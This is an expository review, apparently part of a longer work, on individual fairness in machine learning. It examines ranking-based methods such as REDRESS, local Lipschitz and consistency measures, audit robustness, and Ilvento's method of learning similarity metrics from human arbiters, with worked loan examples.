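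The results are good evidence that REDRESS improves the score it trains on, but much weaker evidence that it is fairer than its rivals, which optimise other things, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. They measured fairness with NDCG@10 and one other ranking measure, and did not report how far apart similar people's outcomes were, which InFoRM is designed to reduce.

The lists treated as correct were also proxies. On ACM, a high score with feature similarity means that the predictions preserved an order based on the words in papers' abstracts. The score does not measure whether papers with similar vocabulary deserve similar predictions, and that question has little bearing on loans or jobs.

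Later reruns support the direction of the effect but not always its size. *SaGIF* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested REDRESS with a GCN on six datasets, three of them from the original study, and REDRESS beat the ordinary network's NDCG@10 on every one. On ACM, however, REDRESS raised the score from 33.31 to 33.82, compared with 47.33 to 49.13 in the 2021 study. The two studies' scores for the ordinary network differ by 14 points, many times the improvement that either found. Their results are much closer for a simpler design, the simplifying graph convolutional network (SGC). With SGC, REDRESS raised the ACM score from 55.75 to 58.64 in 2021 and from 57.15 to 59.65 in the rerun.

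InFoRM also did better in Zhu and colleagues' tests than it had in 2021. With a GCN, it improved NDCG@10 on all six datasets, though only slightly on some. These included ACM, where it had lost 7.5 points in 2021. With the SGC, it again did badly on ACM. So it isn't safe to conclude from the 2021 table that penalising absolute gaps makes the rankings worse.

### What a perfect match allows

A more basic objection is that a bank can satisfy the ranking definition and still treat nearly identical people very differently. Suppose A and B are 0.02 apart, B and C are 0.49 apart, and A and C are 0.50 apart. A rule that gives A, B and C approval chances of 0.10, 0.50 and 1.00 satisfies the definition, and so does a rule that gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90. The difference between A's and B's chances is 0.40 under the first rule and 0.01 under the second.

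| Pair | Distance d | Outcome gap, first rule | Outcome gap, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Under both rules, A's and B's outcomes are closer to each other than to C's, and C's outcome is closer to B's than to A's. For each individual, ranking the other two by similarity of outcome therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance, so both rules score a perfect NDCG. But the first rule puts A and B 40 points apart, although they are almost the same. The Lipschitz condition with L = 1 allows a gap of at most 2 points between them, so the first rule violates it and the second satisfies it.

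Rankings can protect A and B better when there are more than three applicants, but the protection then depends on the other applicants. Suppose that 26 applicants form a line, each 0.02 from the next, and that A and B are the first two. Everyone inside the line has two equally near neighbours. If their chances of approval must also be equally near, as REDRESS's target of ½ implies, the chances must change in equal steps along the line. With 25 steps, A and B can be at most 4 points apart, far less than the earlier 40. If the other 24 applicants leave, the bank may widen that gap, though nothing about A or B has changed. The Lipschitz condition limits the gap to 2 points however many others apply.

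Isolated people cause the reverse problem. The dentist and the gambler from the earlier example are each other's nearest peers, but a bank might reasonably give the dentist a 0.95 chance, a salaried clerk 0.90 and the gambler 0.20. The ranking definition doesn't allow this, because it requires the dentist's outcome to be closer to the gambler's than to the clerk's. REDRESS can't represent a person with no real peers, because it gives everyone a top ten, and the tenth person may differ from them in every respect that matters.

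The ranking definition can even require unwanted differences in outcomes. A bank that approves every applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition but not the ranking definition, because the outcome gap between any two applicants is zero, so the gaps don't rank more similar people ahead of less similar ones. REDRESS would push the bank to give applicants different outcomes.

Sometimes no rule can satisfy the required similarity ranking. Suppose four applicants have every combination of high or low income and high or low debt, and each difference counts equally. Each applicant's outcome should then be furthest from that of their opposite, the applicant who differs in both respects. If the four are ordered by their chance of approval, the lowest and highest must be opposites because they are furthest apart. The two in the middle must then also be opposites, but each is at least as far from one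 of the end applicants as from the other middle one. A single probability of approval therefore can't produce the required order. Networks that predict five or fifteen categories can satisfy more rankings because they output several probabilities, but a lender usually has only one decision to make.

### Extending REDRESS

Researchers have worked on the computing resources REDRESS needs, the judgements it can use, the size of outcome gaps and the similarity matrix. To address scale, Salganik and colleagues replaced the GCN, which normally has to hold the whole network in memory during training, with GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE samples a few of each person's contacts and trains on small batches of people, in this case 32 at a time.

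REDRESS raised fairness scores but made the models much worse at predicting links. On BlogCatalog, with cosine similarity, it raised NDCG@10, the fairness score, from 16.60 to 19.64 for an ordinary GCN and from 29.95 to 52.02 for GraphSAGE. AUC for link prediction fell from 86.75 to 64.15 for the GCN and from 90.86 to 71.27 for GraphSAGE. The drops in AUC on Flickr were similar.

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, REDRESS slightly improved the GCN's AUC on BlogCatalog. Salganik and colleagues attribute the difference to γ, which they set to 1 and believed the original study had tuned. But Dong and colleagues report using γ = 1 as well, so something else must explain the difference. Until someone finds the cause, the small accuracy losses they reported in 2021 look less reliable.

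Fairness also depended on the number of sampled contacts, rising from 46.29 with 35 contacts at each step to 58.04 with five. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to local detail that training on a whole network smooths away. A simpler explanation may be that a network that mixes in fewer contacts keeps its output closer to each person's own features, and the score compares the output with those features. A model that copied its input would get a perfect score. With ten contacts, the model had the second-highest fairness score, 56.95, but its AUC was 46.24, which is worse than guessing.

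#### Yes-or-no judgements

REDRESS also needs graded similarities. If an expert only marks pairs as similar or not similar, everyone marked as similar to Ana ties for first place and everyone else ties for last, which leaves little to rank. *GFairHint* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed for such judgements. The method builds a second network, the fairness graph, that links people who count as similar. If the similarities are graded, it links each person to the k people most similar to them instead.

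Xu and colleagues then hide some of these links and train a graph neural network to predict them, which requires it to give linked people similar internal representations. They save each person's representation as a "fairness hint" and attach it to the main model's representation of that person. Two further layers make the final prediction from both. Because the main model needs no ranking loss, the extra computation during its training grows only in proportion to the number of people. Developers can also reuse the hints with other models.

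On a citation network with 90,941 training papers, hints raised a GCN's NDCG@10 much more than REDRESS did. The score was 75.01 with neither method, 75.25 with REDRESS, 81.93 with hints and 85.48 with both. Accuracy stayed within two points throughout. On the physics network, however, two of the three designs scored lower with hints alone than with no fairness method.

The test with human judgements is more relevant to fairness, though it compares 1,994 American neighbourhoods rather than people. The model predicts whether a neighbourhood is violent, and two neighbourhoods count as similar if residents gave them the same star rating for safety. Xu and colleagues measured consistency, which falls as the outcomes of similar neighbourhoods differ more. Their method raised it from 54.80 to 62.76 with a GCN, but only from 62.09 to 62.26 with GraphSAGE, well within the variation between runs. REDRESS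 did not improve consistency, but it had no access to the ratings and ranked neighbourhoods by their recorded features. The result is therefore better evidence for using residents' judgements than for choosing hints over rankings.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the hints are individually fair, but to do so they return to a limit on distance, nearly the same as InFoRM's bound of ε divided by similarity. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak because the distance between hints never exceeds 1, and in practice ε is above 0.9 for similarities computed from features. Two people who are similar according to the fairness graph could have hints 0.9 apart and still satisfy the limit. The proof also covers only the hints, and the final predictions depend on other information too.

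#### A limit on sensitivity

Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi (2024), in *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness*, brought a form of the Lipschitz condition back to reduce large gaps. Their method, JacoLip, uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each of a model's outputs changes in response to a small change in each input. For each person, JacoLip combines these rates into one number for how sensitive the predictions are to that person's features. It takes the largest such number in the network, multiplies it by a weight μ and adds it to the training loss:

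L_total = L_utility + μ · maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖,

where Jᵢ contains the rates for person i and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of their squares.

This addresses the weakness that A and B exposed. If predictions change slowly with features, two people with nearly identical features and contacts should get nearly identical outcomes. The protection is incomplete because Jᵢ leaves out the influence of other people's features, which a graph neural network mixes in. Jia and colleagues chose this local version partly to keep the calculation manageable. On the Facebook network, it increased the time per training step by about 5% and memory use by about 1%.

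Jia and colleagues say that limiting sensitivity also preserves rankings, but they don't derive the connection, and it doesn't hold in general. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has zero sensitivity but no useful ranking. In their own tests, too large a penalty also harmed rankings. On the computer science network, with feature similarity, a penalty weight μ of 0.0001 raised NDCG@10 to 68.32, from 50.84 with no penalty, but a μ of 0.1 lowered it to 37.67 and cut accuracy from about 90% to 60%.

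A moderate penalty does seem to improve rankings. JacoLip alone had a higher NDCG@10 than the ordinary network in all 24 settings from 2021, and a higher one than REDRESS in eight, although its penalty doesn't use the similarity matrix. Adding the penalty to REDRESS raised its NDCG@10 in 23 settings. With a GCN on ACM and feature similarity, the combination scored 53.62, against 49.13 for REDRESS alone. But the comparison figures are those Dong and colleagues published, and the ordinary network's score on ACM varies so much between studies that a different set-up could explain part of the four-point gain.

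One of the tests of μ, the penalty's weight, is also hard to explain. At one millionth, the penalty should barely affect training, but NDCG@10 on the computer science network was still 66.26 with feature similarity, more than 15 points above the score with no penalty. Something besides the penalty probably differed between those runs. With similarity based on contacts, the score fell almost to its no-penalty level, as expected.

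#### Which ranking to match

The other extensions leave open where the correct ranking comes from. It is usually based on either people's features or their contacts, and Zhu and colleagues found that these two rankings rarely agree. For each person, they listed the ten most similar others by features and the ten most similar by contacts, then counted how many names appeared on both lists. In the ACM network and the two co-author networks, the overlap was low for most people. Two classmates, for example, may have the same friends but little else in common. A model that matches one list closely will therefore often match the other poorly, and REDRESS provides no way to decide which list is right.

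People with more overlap also had higher fairness scores, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is the source of individual unfairness in these networks. Their evidence is a correlation, but the mechanism is plausible. A graph neural network makes connected people's predictions more alike, which preserves the ranking by feature similarity only if connected people also have similar features. If this is right, NDCG@10 partly measures a property of the dataset that a fairness method can do little about.

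The proposed method, SaGIF, combines both kinds of similarity in one matrix. The main experiments use topology fusion, which links each person to the others with the most similar features, averages this new network with the original one, and compares people by their connections in the result. An alternative, feature fusion, turns the lengths of the shortest paths between people into extra features. SaGIF then trains a separate part of the model to reproduce the combined similarities. This part fits the similarity values and not just their order, so their scale matters again.

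Topology fusion gives features and contacts equal weight. This is a choice about what makes people similar, and the prediction task doesn't require it. In a loan decision, for example, a person's contacts might deserve no weight at all.

With a GCN, SaGIF had a higher NDCG@10 than REDRESS on four of six datasets, but by less than half a point each time. On the physics network, its score was five points lower. Gains were larger with the SGC. On ACM, for example, the score rose from 59.65 to 63.13. Zhu and colleagues calculated all these scores against feature similarity alone, to keep them comparable with earlier work. The experiments therefore test how well SaGIF reproduces rankings based only on features, which its designers consider incomplete. They do not test whether the combined matrix is better at finding people who deserve similar treatment.

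## Comparing each person with a local neighbourhood

Rankings discard the size of every distance. A more modest change keeps the distances but uses only the small ones. Individual fairness concerns similar people, so a bank has little reason to compare a salaried clerk with a professional gambler. If it never compares them, it doesn't need to know whether the distance between them is 0.6 or 0.9.

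Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, reached this view while trying to make existing models fairer by adjusting their outputs, without retraining. They first looked for the outputs closest to the model's own that met the Lipschitz condition for every pair. These strayed so far from the originals that they performed poorly, which Petersen and colleagues blame on the limits the condition sets for dissimilar people. They therefore apply the condition only within a radius τ:

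D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) whenever d(x, y) ≤ τ.

A local Lipschitz condition compares each person only with others in their neighbourhood. In one example, a model shows an advertisement for a Python programming job to Charlie and Dave but not to Alice, whose qualifications match Charlie's. Comparing Alice with Charlie is enough to reveal the fault, and her distance from unqualified candidates doesn't matter.

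In practice, Petersen and colleagues minimise the change to the model's outputs plus a penalty on the squared gaps between similar people's outputs. The penalty has the same form as InFoRM's bias but leaves out every pair farther apart than τ. Suppose the model gives two applicants with a similarity of 1 chances of 0.90 and 0.50. With a penalty weight of 1, the adjusted chances are 0.77 and 0.63. They found that this smoothing reduced bias more than enforcing the global condition did, and preserved accuracy better.

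However, the local condition can still limit how differently two people are treated even when it never compares them directly. Suppose applicants form a line, each 0.02 from the next, with L = 1 and τ = 0.05. Two applicants 0.40 apart are not compared directly, but they are separated by twenty steps of at most 2 percentage points each, so their chances can differ by at most 40 points, the same cap the global condition sets. The local condition is looser only for pairs with no chain of close neighbours between them, or whose shortest chain is longer than the direct distance. Large distances don't need to be calibrated separately, but errors in the small distances add up along the chain.

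### Radius or nearest neighbours

A person's neighbours can be either everyone within the fixed radius τ or the k nearest people, however far away they are. Taking the k nearest adapts to crowded and sparse areas and, like a top-k ranking, uses only the order of the distances.

Both have trouble with outliers. Suppose six loan applicants differ only in the share of their income they spend on debt repayments. For P, Q, R, S and T the shares are 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, and the bank gives them chances of 68%, 66%, 64%, 62% and 60%. Z's share is 0.70, and the bank gives Z a 10% chance.

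| Applicant | Peers within τ = 0.05 | Gap from their average | Two nearest peers | Gap from their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | 3 points | Q, R | 3 points |
| R | P, Q, S, T | 0 | Q, S | 0 |
| Z | none | undefined | T, S | 51 points |

With the radius, Z has no peers, so the bank could give Z any chance, high or low, without breaking the local condition. With two nearest neighbours, Z seems to be treated very unfairly compared with T and S, even though they spend less than half as much of their income on debt as Z does. The nearest-neighbour relation is also one-sided, since T and S are Z's nearest neighbours but Z is not among theirs.

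### Consistency scores

The usual way to turn nearest neighbours into a measure of fairness is the consistency score, which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues trace to work by Zemel and colleagues in 2013. The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes it, with five neighbours as the default:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σⱼ f(xⱼ)|,

where n is the number of people and j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i. The six applicants score 0.905 with k = 2. Without Z the score is 0.988, so nearly all the measured unfairness comes from one remote comparison. A bank that wanted a better score could get it by raising Z's chance to 61%.

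The formula compares a person's probability with the average of their neighbours' probabilities, so someone with a 50% chance whose neighbours have 0% and 100% counts as perfectly consistent. In *iFair* (2018), Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum instead average the absolute gaps between the person and each of ten neighbours, which they describe as fixing a minor bug. The two versions differ only for probabilities, because for yes-or-no decisions both equal the share of neighbours who received the same decision.

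(The name is also a source of confusion. The "prediction consistency" that Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024), in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, examine involves no neighbours. It measures whether a decision stays the same when someone changes a sensitive attribute, such as the person's recorded ethnic group. They warn that it can mislead, because on German credit data an ordinary model matched fairness-trained ones on some attributes.)

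A single average score can hide people who are treated badly, and it depends on the distance used to select neighbours. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues attribute both criticisms to Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, but still use the score because it is simple. In *Beyond Consistency* (2025), Waller and colleagues score each person separately. For yes-or-no decisions, a person's score is the share of their neighbours who receive the same decision. They also report the proportion of people whose score reaches a threshold δ.

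Suppose that under one model 90% of people get the same prediction as all their neighbours and 10% get the same prediction as none, while under another everyone gets the same prediction as nine neighbours out of ten. Mean consistency is 0.9 for both. The proportion of people whose score reaches δ = 0.5 is 0.9 for the first model and 1 for the second, so unlike the mean, it shows that some people have low consistency under the first model. A further summary adds up the scores that reach δ and divides by the whole population, but it is 0.9 for both models and so doesn't distinguish them.

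### A weighted average of peers

Zhao and Ng extend this per-person approach to probabilities and other numerical predictions, and use it to train models as well as audit them. They return to a fixed radius but give closer peers more weight:

W[i, j] = exp(−γ · d(i, j)²) if d(i, j) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here γ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Dividing each person's weights by their total gives shares P[i, j] that add up to 1. The residual is the difference between a person's prediction and the weighted average:

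rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ P[i, j] f(xⱼ).

Its absolute value is the person's unfairness score. For training, Zhao and Ng add the mean squared residual to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

L_total = L_task + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ².

The weights mattered little in the main experiments. With γ = 0.001 and τ = 5, a peer at the edge of the radius gets 97.5% of the weight of an identical person, so the average is almost unweighted.

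Each person also counts as their own neighbour, which keeps the formula defined for people with no peers but shrinks the residual for people with few peers. If someone's only peer has a predicted chance 40 points higher, their own prediction makes up half of the average they are compared with, so their residual is about 20 points instead of 40.

Averaging probabilities also assumes that a given percentage-point gap means the same thing anywhere between 0% and 100%. Zhao and Ng test an alternative that averages the logarithms of the odds. Chances of 1% and 50% then average to about 9% instead of 25.5%. The two versions often gave similar trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.

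#### The link to the Lipschitz condition

If a model meets the local Lipschitz condition, every residual is small. Because the shares add up to 1, the residual is the weighted average of the gaps between a person and their peers, with the signs kept. Dropping the signs can only increase it, and the condition limits each gap to L · d, which is at most Lτ:

|rᵢ| = |Σⱼ P[i, j] (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))| ≤ Σⱼ P[i, j] |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| ≤ Lτ.

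The bound on each residual is Lτ, where L is the Lipschitz constant (Zhao and Ng write it as c). With L = 1 and τ = 0.05, no residual exceeds 5 percentage points. With τ = 5, as in their experiments, the bound restricts probabilities only if L is below 0.2, because no residual can exceed 1.

The reverse doesn't hold, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In one of Zhao and Ng's examples, a person has a prediction of 0.5 and two peers have 0.2 and 0.9. The average gap is 0.35, but the residual is only 0.05.

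If every residual is exactly zero, each person's prediction equals the average of their peers' predictions. The peers of the person with the highest prediction must then all share that prediction, because none can have a higher one to offset a lower one. The same applies to the peers' peers, and so on. Perfect local consistency therefore gives the same prediction to everyone connected by a chain of peers, whereas the local Lipschitz condition would let predictions change gradually along the chain. A small penalty on the residuals may remove odd individual results, but a very large one pushes the model towards giving whole populations the same prediction.

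#### People without peers, and changing cohorts

Someone with no peers within τ has a residual of zero because the average contains only their own prediction, so Z would count as perfectly treated. Zhao and Ng say this isn't evidence of fairness, and recommend reporting the share of people who have at least one peer. In their main experiments, that share was above 98% on four datasets for classification and regression, but only about 75% on WHAS, a small set of heart-attack patients. Their main violation rate still includes people without peers, who can never count as violations.

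The residual also depends on who else is in the data. If a second applicant with a debt share of 0.68 and a 60% chance joined the six, Z's residual would go from zero to about 25 points, even though Z and the bank's treatment of Z had stayed the same. Zhao and Ng suggest comparing new applicants with a fixed reference population. This makes scores repeatable, but someone has to decide who belongs in that population.

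### Zhao and Ng's experiments

Zhao and Ng tested the method on seven datasets. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 in Adult (46,447 people) and whether a defendant will reoffend within two years in COMPAS (7,214 people). Two regression datasets cover salaries and medical charges, and three survival datasets cover the time until death or rearrest. Zhao and Ng mainly compared their method with a penalty on pairwise gaps like the one Petersen and colleagues use, but added during training.

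On Adult, the two penalties performed almost identically. When λ was set so that about 18% of people had a residual above half a percentage point, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on everyone else) was 73.7% with the residual penalty and 73.5% with the pairwise one. SenSeI, an earlier training method, reached 71.0% with slightly more violations. The comparison uses one split of the data, so the 0.2-point difference between the penalties may be noise.

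The two penalties were tested unevenly on the salary data, where the residual penalty's advantage looks much larger. The residual penalty with λ = 0.3 reduced the typical prediction error from 5,252 to 5,097, while the pairwise penalty with λ = 0.1 roughly doubled it to 10,749. But the pairwise penalty also more than halved the average gap between comparable employees, while the residual penalty reduced it by only about a tenth. Zhao and Ng warn that the two weights are not on the same scale, and 0.1 was the smallest positive weight tried. A much smaller pairwise weight might have done as well as the residual penalty.

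Strong penalties affected predictive performance very differently across datasets. With λ = 500, the average gap between comparable people fell from 26 to 20 points on Adult, with hardly any loss of AUC. On COMPAS it fell from 28 to 9 points, but AUC dropped from 0.674 to 0.618. This average ignores the direction of each gap, so the improvement can't come from positive and negative gaps cancelling out. On WHAS, over five runs, a strong penalty reduced the share of patients ranked in the right order of risk from about 67% to 54%, close to guessing. On ROSSI, a set of 432 released prisoners, the same share rose from 56% to 64%.

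A variant of the penalty puts more emphasis on the largest residuals. On the salary data, with λ = 1, this variant cut the share of people above the tolerance from 7.6% to 1.3% but increased the average error from about 8,200 to 10,900.

#### The effect of the radius

Zhao and Ng also varied τ, setting it to include the closest 5% of all pairs, then progressively more, up to 25%. They trained a new model for each value of τ.

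| Dataset | τ | Pairs included | People without peers | Performance | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.75 | 5% | 2.9% | Balanced accuracy 75.7% | 0.152 |
| Adult | 6.75 | 25% | 0.4% | Balanced accuracy 74.9% | 0.223 |
| Salaries | 3.45 | 5% | 0% | Typical error 5,371 | 0.076 |
| Salaries | 4.79 | 25% | 0% | Typical error 6,674 | 0.176 |
| WHAS | 2.45 | 5% | 10% | Correct risk order 72% | 0.614 |
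| WHAS | 3.41 | 25% | 3% | Correct risk order 68% | 0.724 |

A wider radius left fewer people without peers but made predictions worse. It also raised the average residual, since people are less like the average of a more varied group. A regulator who capped the average residual at 0.2 would pass the Adult model with the smaller radius and fail the one with the larger radius. The choice of radius can therefore decide the result, as the choice of similarity formula did for recommender systems.

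The table also shows that local comparison still has the calibration problem. The main experiments use τ = 5 for every dataset. That radius includes between 5% and 10% of pairs on Adult, but more than 25% on the salary data. Even on Adult, the average person in the test set has several hundred peers, so "similar" is defined loosely.

Such wide neighbourhoods may explain why Zhao and Ng's score and Waller and colleagues' score disagree about individuals. Both scores improved as λ increased. On COMPAS, for instance, mean consistency among the five nearest neighbours rose from 0.88 to 0.99. But before any penalty was applied, the two scores' rankings of people by inconsistency correlated at only about 0.26 on Adult and hardly at all on COMPAS.

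Zhao and Ng point out that Waller and colleagues' score uses yes-or-no decisions, so two people just on either side of the cut-off look very different. This can't explain one of their own examples from Adult, a person with a predicted chance of 4% whose five nearest neighbours all received the opposite decision. This person's residual was among the smallest in the dataset, probably because the five close neighbours barely affected an average over a much larger group. If so, the wide radius missed the kind of case individual fairness is meant to catch.

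### When the neighbours change

Neighbourhood scores can also change when the model and the people stay the same. Rounding, measurement error or a different way of filling in missing values shifts everyone's data slightly, so some people end up with different nearest neighbours. Maity (2026) works out how large such a shift must be to matter in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*.

The analysis uses a separation margin, which is the distance to the nearest person outside the neighbourhood minus the distance to the furthest person inside it. If nobody moves by more than ε, the distance between two people changes by at most 2ε. The furthest neighbour can get at most 2ε further away and the nearest outsider at most 2ε closer, so the margin shrinks by at most 4ε. If the margin exceeds 4ε, the neighbourhood stays the same.

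For R in the earlier example, the two nearest peers are 0.02 away and the next two are 0.04 away, so the margin is 0.02. R's two nearest neighbours stay the same as long as every applicant's debt share changes by less than 0.005. Margins tend to be small in crowded areas, where many people are at nearly the same distance.

Maity also limits how much the result can change when neighbours do change. If each comparison with a neighbour produces a score between 0 and 1, and the audit averages k of these scores, the result changes by at most the number of people who enter or leave the neighbourhood, divided by k. Audit volatility is the average absolute change in people's scores over many random disturbances.

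The experiments use ten nearest neighbours and a logistic regression, a simple model whose predicted probabilities change smoothly with the features. Maity standardised the numerical features, moved each person by a random distance of up to 0.20, and repeated this 30 times.

| Dataset | Neighbourhoods unchanged | Average number entering or leaving | Audit volatility | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
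| Adult | 76.5% | 0.52 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| Bank Marketing | 70.5% | 0.63 | 0.0015 | 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 51.5% | 2.20 | 0.0043 | 0.220 |

Scores hardly moved even though neighbourhoods changed often. On COMPAS, almost half the neighbourhoods changed, but the average score shifted by less than half a percentage point, about a fiftieth of the theoretical limit. This is reassuring for audits of smooth models, because someone who enters from just outside the neighbourhood usually has nearly the same prediction as the person they replace. Scores could be much less stable for a model with abrupt changes. The disturbances were also mild. Switching to another distance or rescaling a feature, as researchers often do, can move people much further than 0.20. Because volatility is an average, it may also hide a few people whose scores changed a great deal.

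Maity then tested ways of combining the ten comparisons. The median and a trimmed mean, which drops the extremes, were more stable than the ordinary mean, and the worst comparison alone was the least stable. Maity presents this as support for the theory, but the theory's limit is tightest for the ordinary mean. Changing one of ten scores moves their mean by a tenth of the change but can move their median by half of it. The median was probably steadier because it ignores unusual neighbours. This is a drawback in a fairness audit, since an unusual neighbour may be the one similar person the model treated very differently.

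## Recovering a metric from relative human judgements

Rankings, neighbourhoods and consistency scores all need someone to supply distances, or at least an order of similarity. Ilvento proposed asking a person for these instead of computing them from recorded features. On this view, people who know the field already judge similarity by a well-calibrated metric, even if none of them could write it down, and an interviewer can recover much of it with easy questions.

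Ilvento uses the term "arbiter" for the person who answers the questions. An arbiter may be an admissions officer who can compare applicants by talent and work ethic but cannot explain how she infers these from their grades and essays. The arbiter must be fair-minded, free of explicit bias and well informed about the task. Ilvento also assumes that the arbiter never changes her mind, that the distances she gives are consistent with her comparisons, and that different arbiters would give the same answers.

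The arbiter answers two main kinds of query. In a triplet query, the arbiter judges whether person a is more similar to b or to c. In a real-valued query, the arbiter gives the distance between a and b as a number. Ilvento expects real-valued queries to be much harder to answer, because few people are used to producing such numbers and each new one has to be consistent with all the earlier ones. The method therefore uses triplet queries wherever possible.

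### Underestimating on purpose

Suppose the true distance between Ana and Ben is 0.05 and a substitute metric gives 0.03. With L = 1, a bank that follows the substitute keeps their chances within 3 percentage points of each other, which also meets the true limit of 5 points. The substitute endangers fairness only when it overestimates a distance. If it gave 0.10, for example, the bank could break the true limit without knowing it.

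Ilvento therefore looks for a submetric, a substitute that never exceeds the true distance by more than a small error α. A metric that puts everyone at distance 0 would qualify, but the bank would then have to give every applicant the same chance. A useful submetric must also preserve a good part of the original distance for most pairs.

The simplest one starts from a single person r, the representative, and compares everyone's distance from r:

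d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

If Ben is 0.30 from the representative and Carla is 0.45 away, the triangle inequality requires Ben and Carla to be at least 0.15 apart. That minimum is the distance d_r gives for the pair, so d_r can understate a distance but never overstate it.

This safety depends on the arbiter's judgements obeying the triangle inequality. In an earlier example, Ana was 0.05 from Ben and 0.90 from Carla, and Ben was 0.05 from Carla. With Ana as the representative, the formula puts Ben and Carla 0.85 apart, which overestimates their distance by 0.80.

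### Sorting first and measuring later

Ilvento's algorithm first sorts everyone by distance from the representative, r, using only triplet queries of the form "is r more similar to x or to y?" It inserts people into the list one at a time, comparing each new person with the one in the middle, then with the one in the middle of the half where the new person belongs, and so on until their place is clear.

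It then adds numbers to the sorted list:

1. Ask for the distances from r to the first and last people in the list.
2. If the two distances differ by at most α, give everyone in between the smaller one as their label.
3. If they differ by more, split the list into two halves and repeat the procedure on each.

Take eight applicants and α = 0.05.

| Applicants, in order | True distances from r | Label |
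|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.30, 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.61, 0.64 | 0.61 |

The arbiter gives six numbers and never has to measure the second and third applicants. The submetric between two people is the difference between their labels. For the fourth and fifth applicants, this difference is 0.28, while their true distances from r differ by 0.24. Rounding can cause overestimates like this, but they never exceed α. Subtracting 0.05 from every result and replacing negative results with 0 restores the guarantee that no distance is too large.

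For N people, the algorithm needs on the order of N log N triplet queries and, according to Ilvento's theorem, on the order of max(1/α, log N) numerical distances from the arbiter. With 1,000 applicants, sorting takes about 10,000 comparisons at most. With α = 0.05, the theorem suggests a few dozen numerical distances, compared with 999 if the arbiter measured everyone's distance from r directly. This estimate looks somewhat optimistic, because the last step of the proof treats 1/α as a constant. If the sorted distances jump at many scattered places, the count is closer to (1/α) · log N, or about 200 here, which is still far fewer than 999.

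### What one representative misses

Suppose the representative is a salaried clerk, and the arbiter puts both the dentist and the gambler from the earlier example 0.5 away from the clerk. The submetric distance between the dentist and the gambler is then 0, so the bank must give them the same chance of approval. Their true distance could be anything from 0 to 1. Treating them alike satisfies the Lipschitz condition whatever that distance is, but the bank may refuse the dentist a loan as a result.

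The submetric can reverse the arbiter's comparisons. Suppose another applicant is 0.3 from the clerk and 0.2 from the dentist. The arbiter would judge the dentist much more similar to this applicant than to the gambler. But the submetric puts the dentist 0.2 from this applicant and 0 from the gambler. Ilvento acknowledges this problem and notes that in some settings, such as taxation, treating dissimilar people differently may matter as much as treating similar people alike.

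The remedy is to use several representatives and take the largest of their distance estimates for each pair. None of these estimates exceeds the true distance, so the largest doesn't either. A representative helps most with the people closest to it, because d_r understates the distance between two people by at most twice the distance from r to the nearer one. If a second dentist, 0.05 from the first, joins the representatives, the estimated distance between the first dentist and the gambler will be at most 0.10 too low.

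Good coverage therefore requires a representative near almost everyone. Ilvento shows that random selection can achieve this if many people have enough close neighbours. If each of these people has at least a share b of the population nearby, then

(1/b) · ln(1/(bδ))

random representatives are enough, with a probability of failure of at most δ. For b = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, that is 156 representatives.

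At that size, sorting 1,000 applicants around each of 156 representatives takes about 1.5 million triplet queries. Combining the lists takes roughly another 1.1 million judgements about which of two pairs is further apart. The arbiter then gives very few numerical distances, instead of the 156,000 she would need to measure every applicant against every representative. This replaces each number avoided with about 17 relative judgements, so whether it saves effort depends on how much harder it is to give a number than a relative judgement.

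The distance guarantee for random representatives is also weak. Ilvento illustrates the theory with points in a unit square, where 31% of the points have at least 4% of the others within 0.1. A set of representatives within 0.1 of everyone would preserve at least half the distance for 88% of pairs. But the theorem for randomly chosen representatives triples the radius to 0.3, so it guarantees this only for pairs at least 1.2 apart, in a square whose diagonal is about 1.41. Ilvento describes the bounds as conservative and suggests choosing each new representative based on the earlier ones.

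Knowing the form of the metric would help much more. If the arbiter in effect judges people on two qualities and measures the straight-line distance between one person and another, then distances from three well-placed representatives are enough to locate everyone, just as distances from three known points fix a position on a map. Ilvento thinks such a simple structure is plausible because nobody can hold two complete college applications in mind and compare them line by line.

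### Imprecise arbiters and new applicants

Ilvento also considers an arbiter who can't make arbitrarily fine distinctions. This arbiter may judge a comparison "too close to call", and her numerical answers may be off by up to α_H. Sorting becomes easier because people at indistinguishable distances share a place in the list, and the number of numerical answers needed no longer grows with the population. But the submetric can now overstate a distance by up to 4α_H. If the arbiter's answers are accurate to within 0.05, the overstatement can reach 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 from every distance ensures that none is overstated, but any pair whose submetric distance was below 0.20 then has to receive identical treatment.

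So far the method covers only people the arbiter has placed in a list. For new applicants, Ilvento trains yes-or-no predictors on the arbiter's labels. Each one predicts from an applicant's record whether that person is within a set distance, such as 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, of a particular representative. If the predictions for those thresholds are no, yes and yes, the method places the applicant between 0.25 and 0.50 away. When the predictions contradict each other, the method picks the threshold that agrees with most of them. If the predictors are accurate enough, the resulting submetric overstates only a small share of pairwise distances by more than the widest gap between thresholds.

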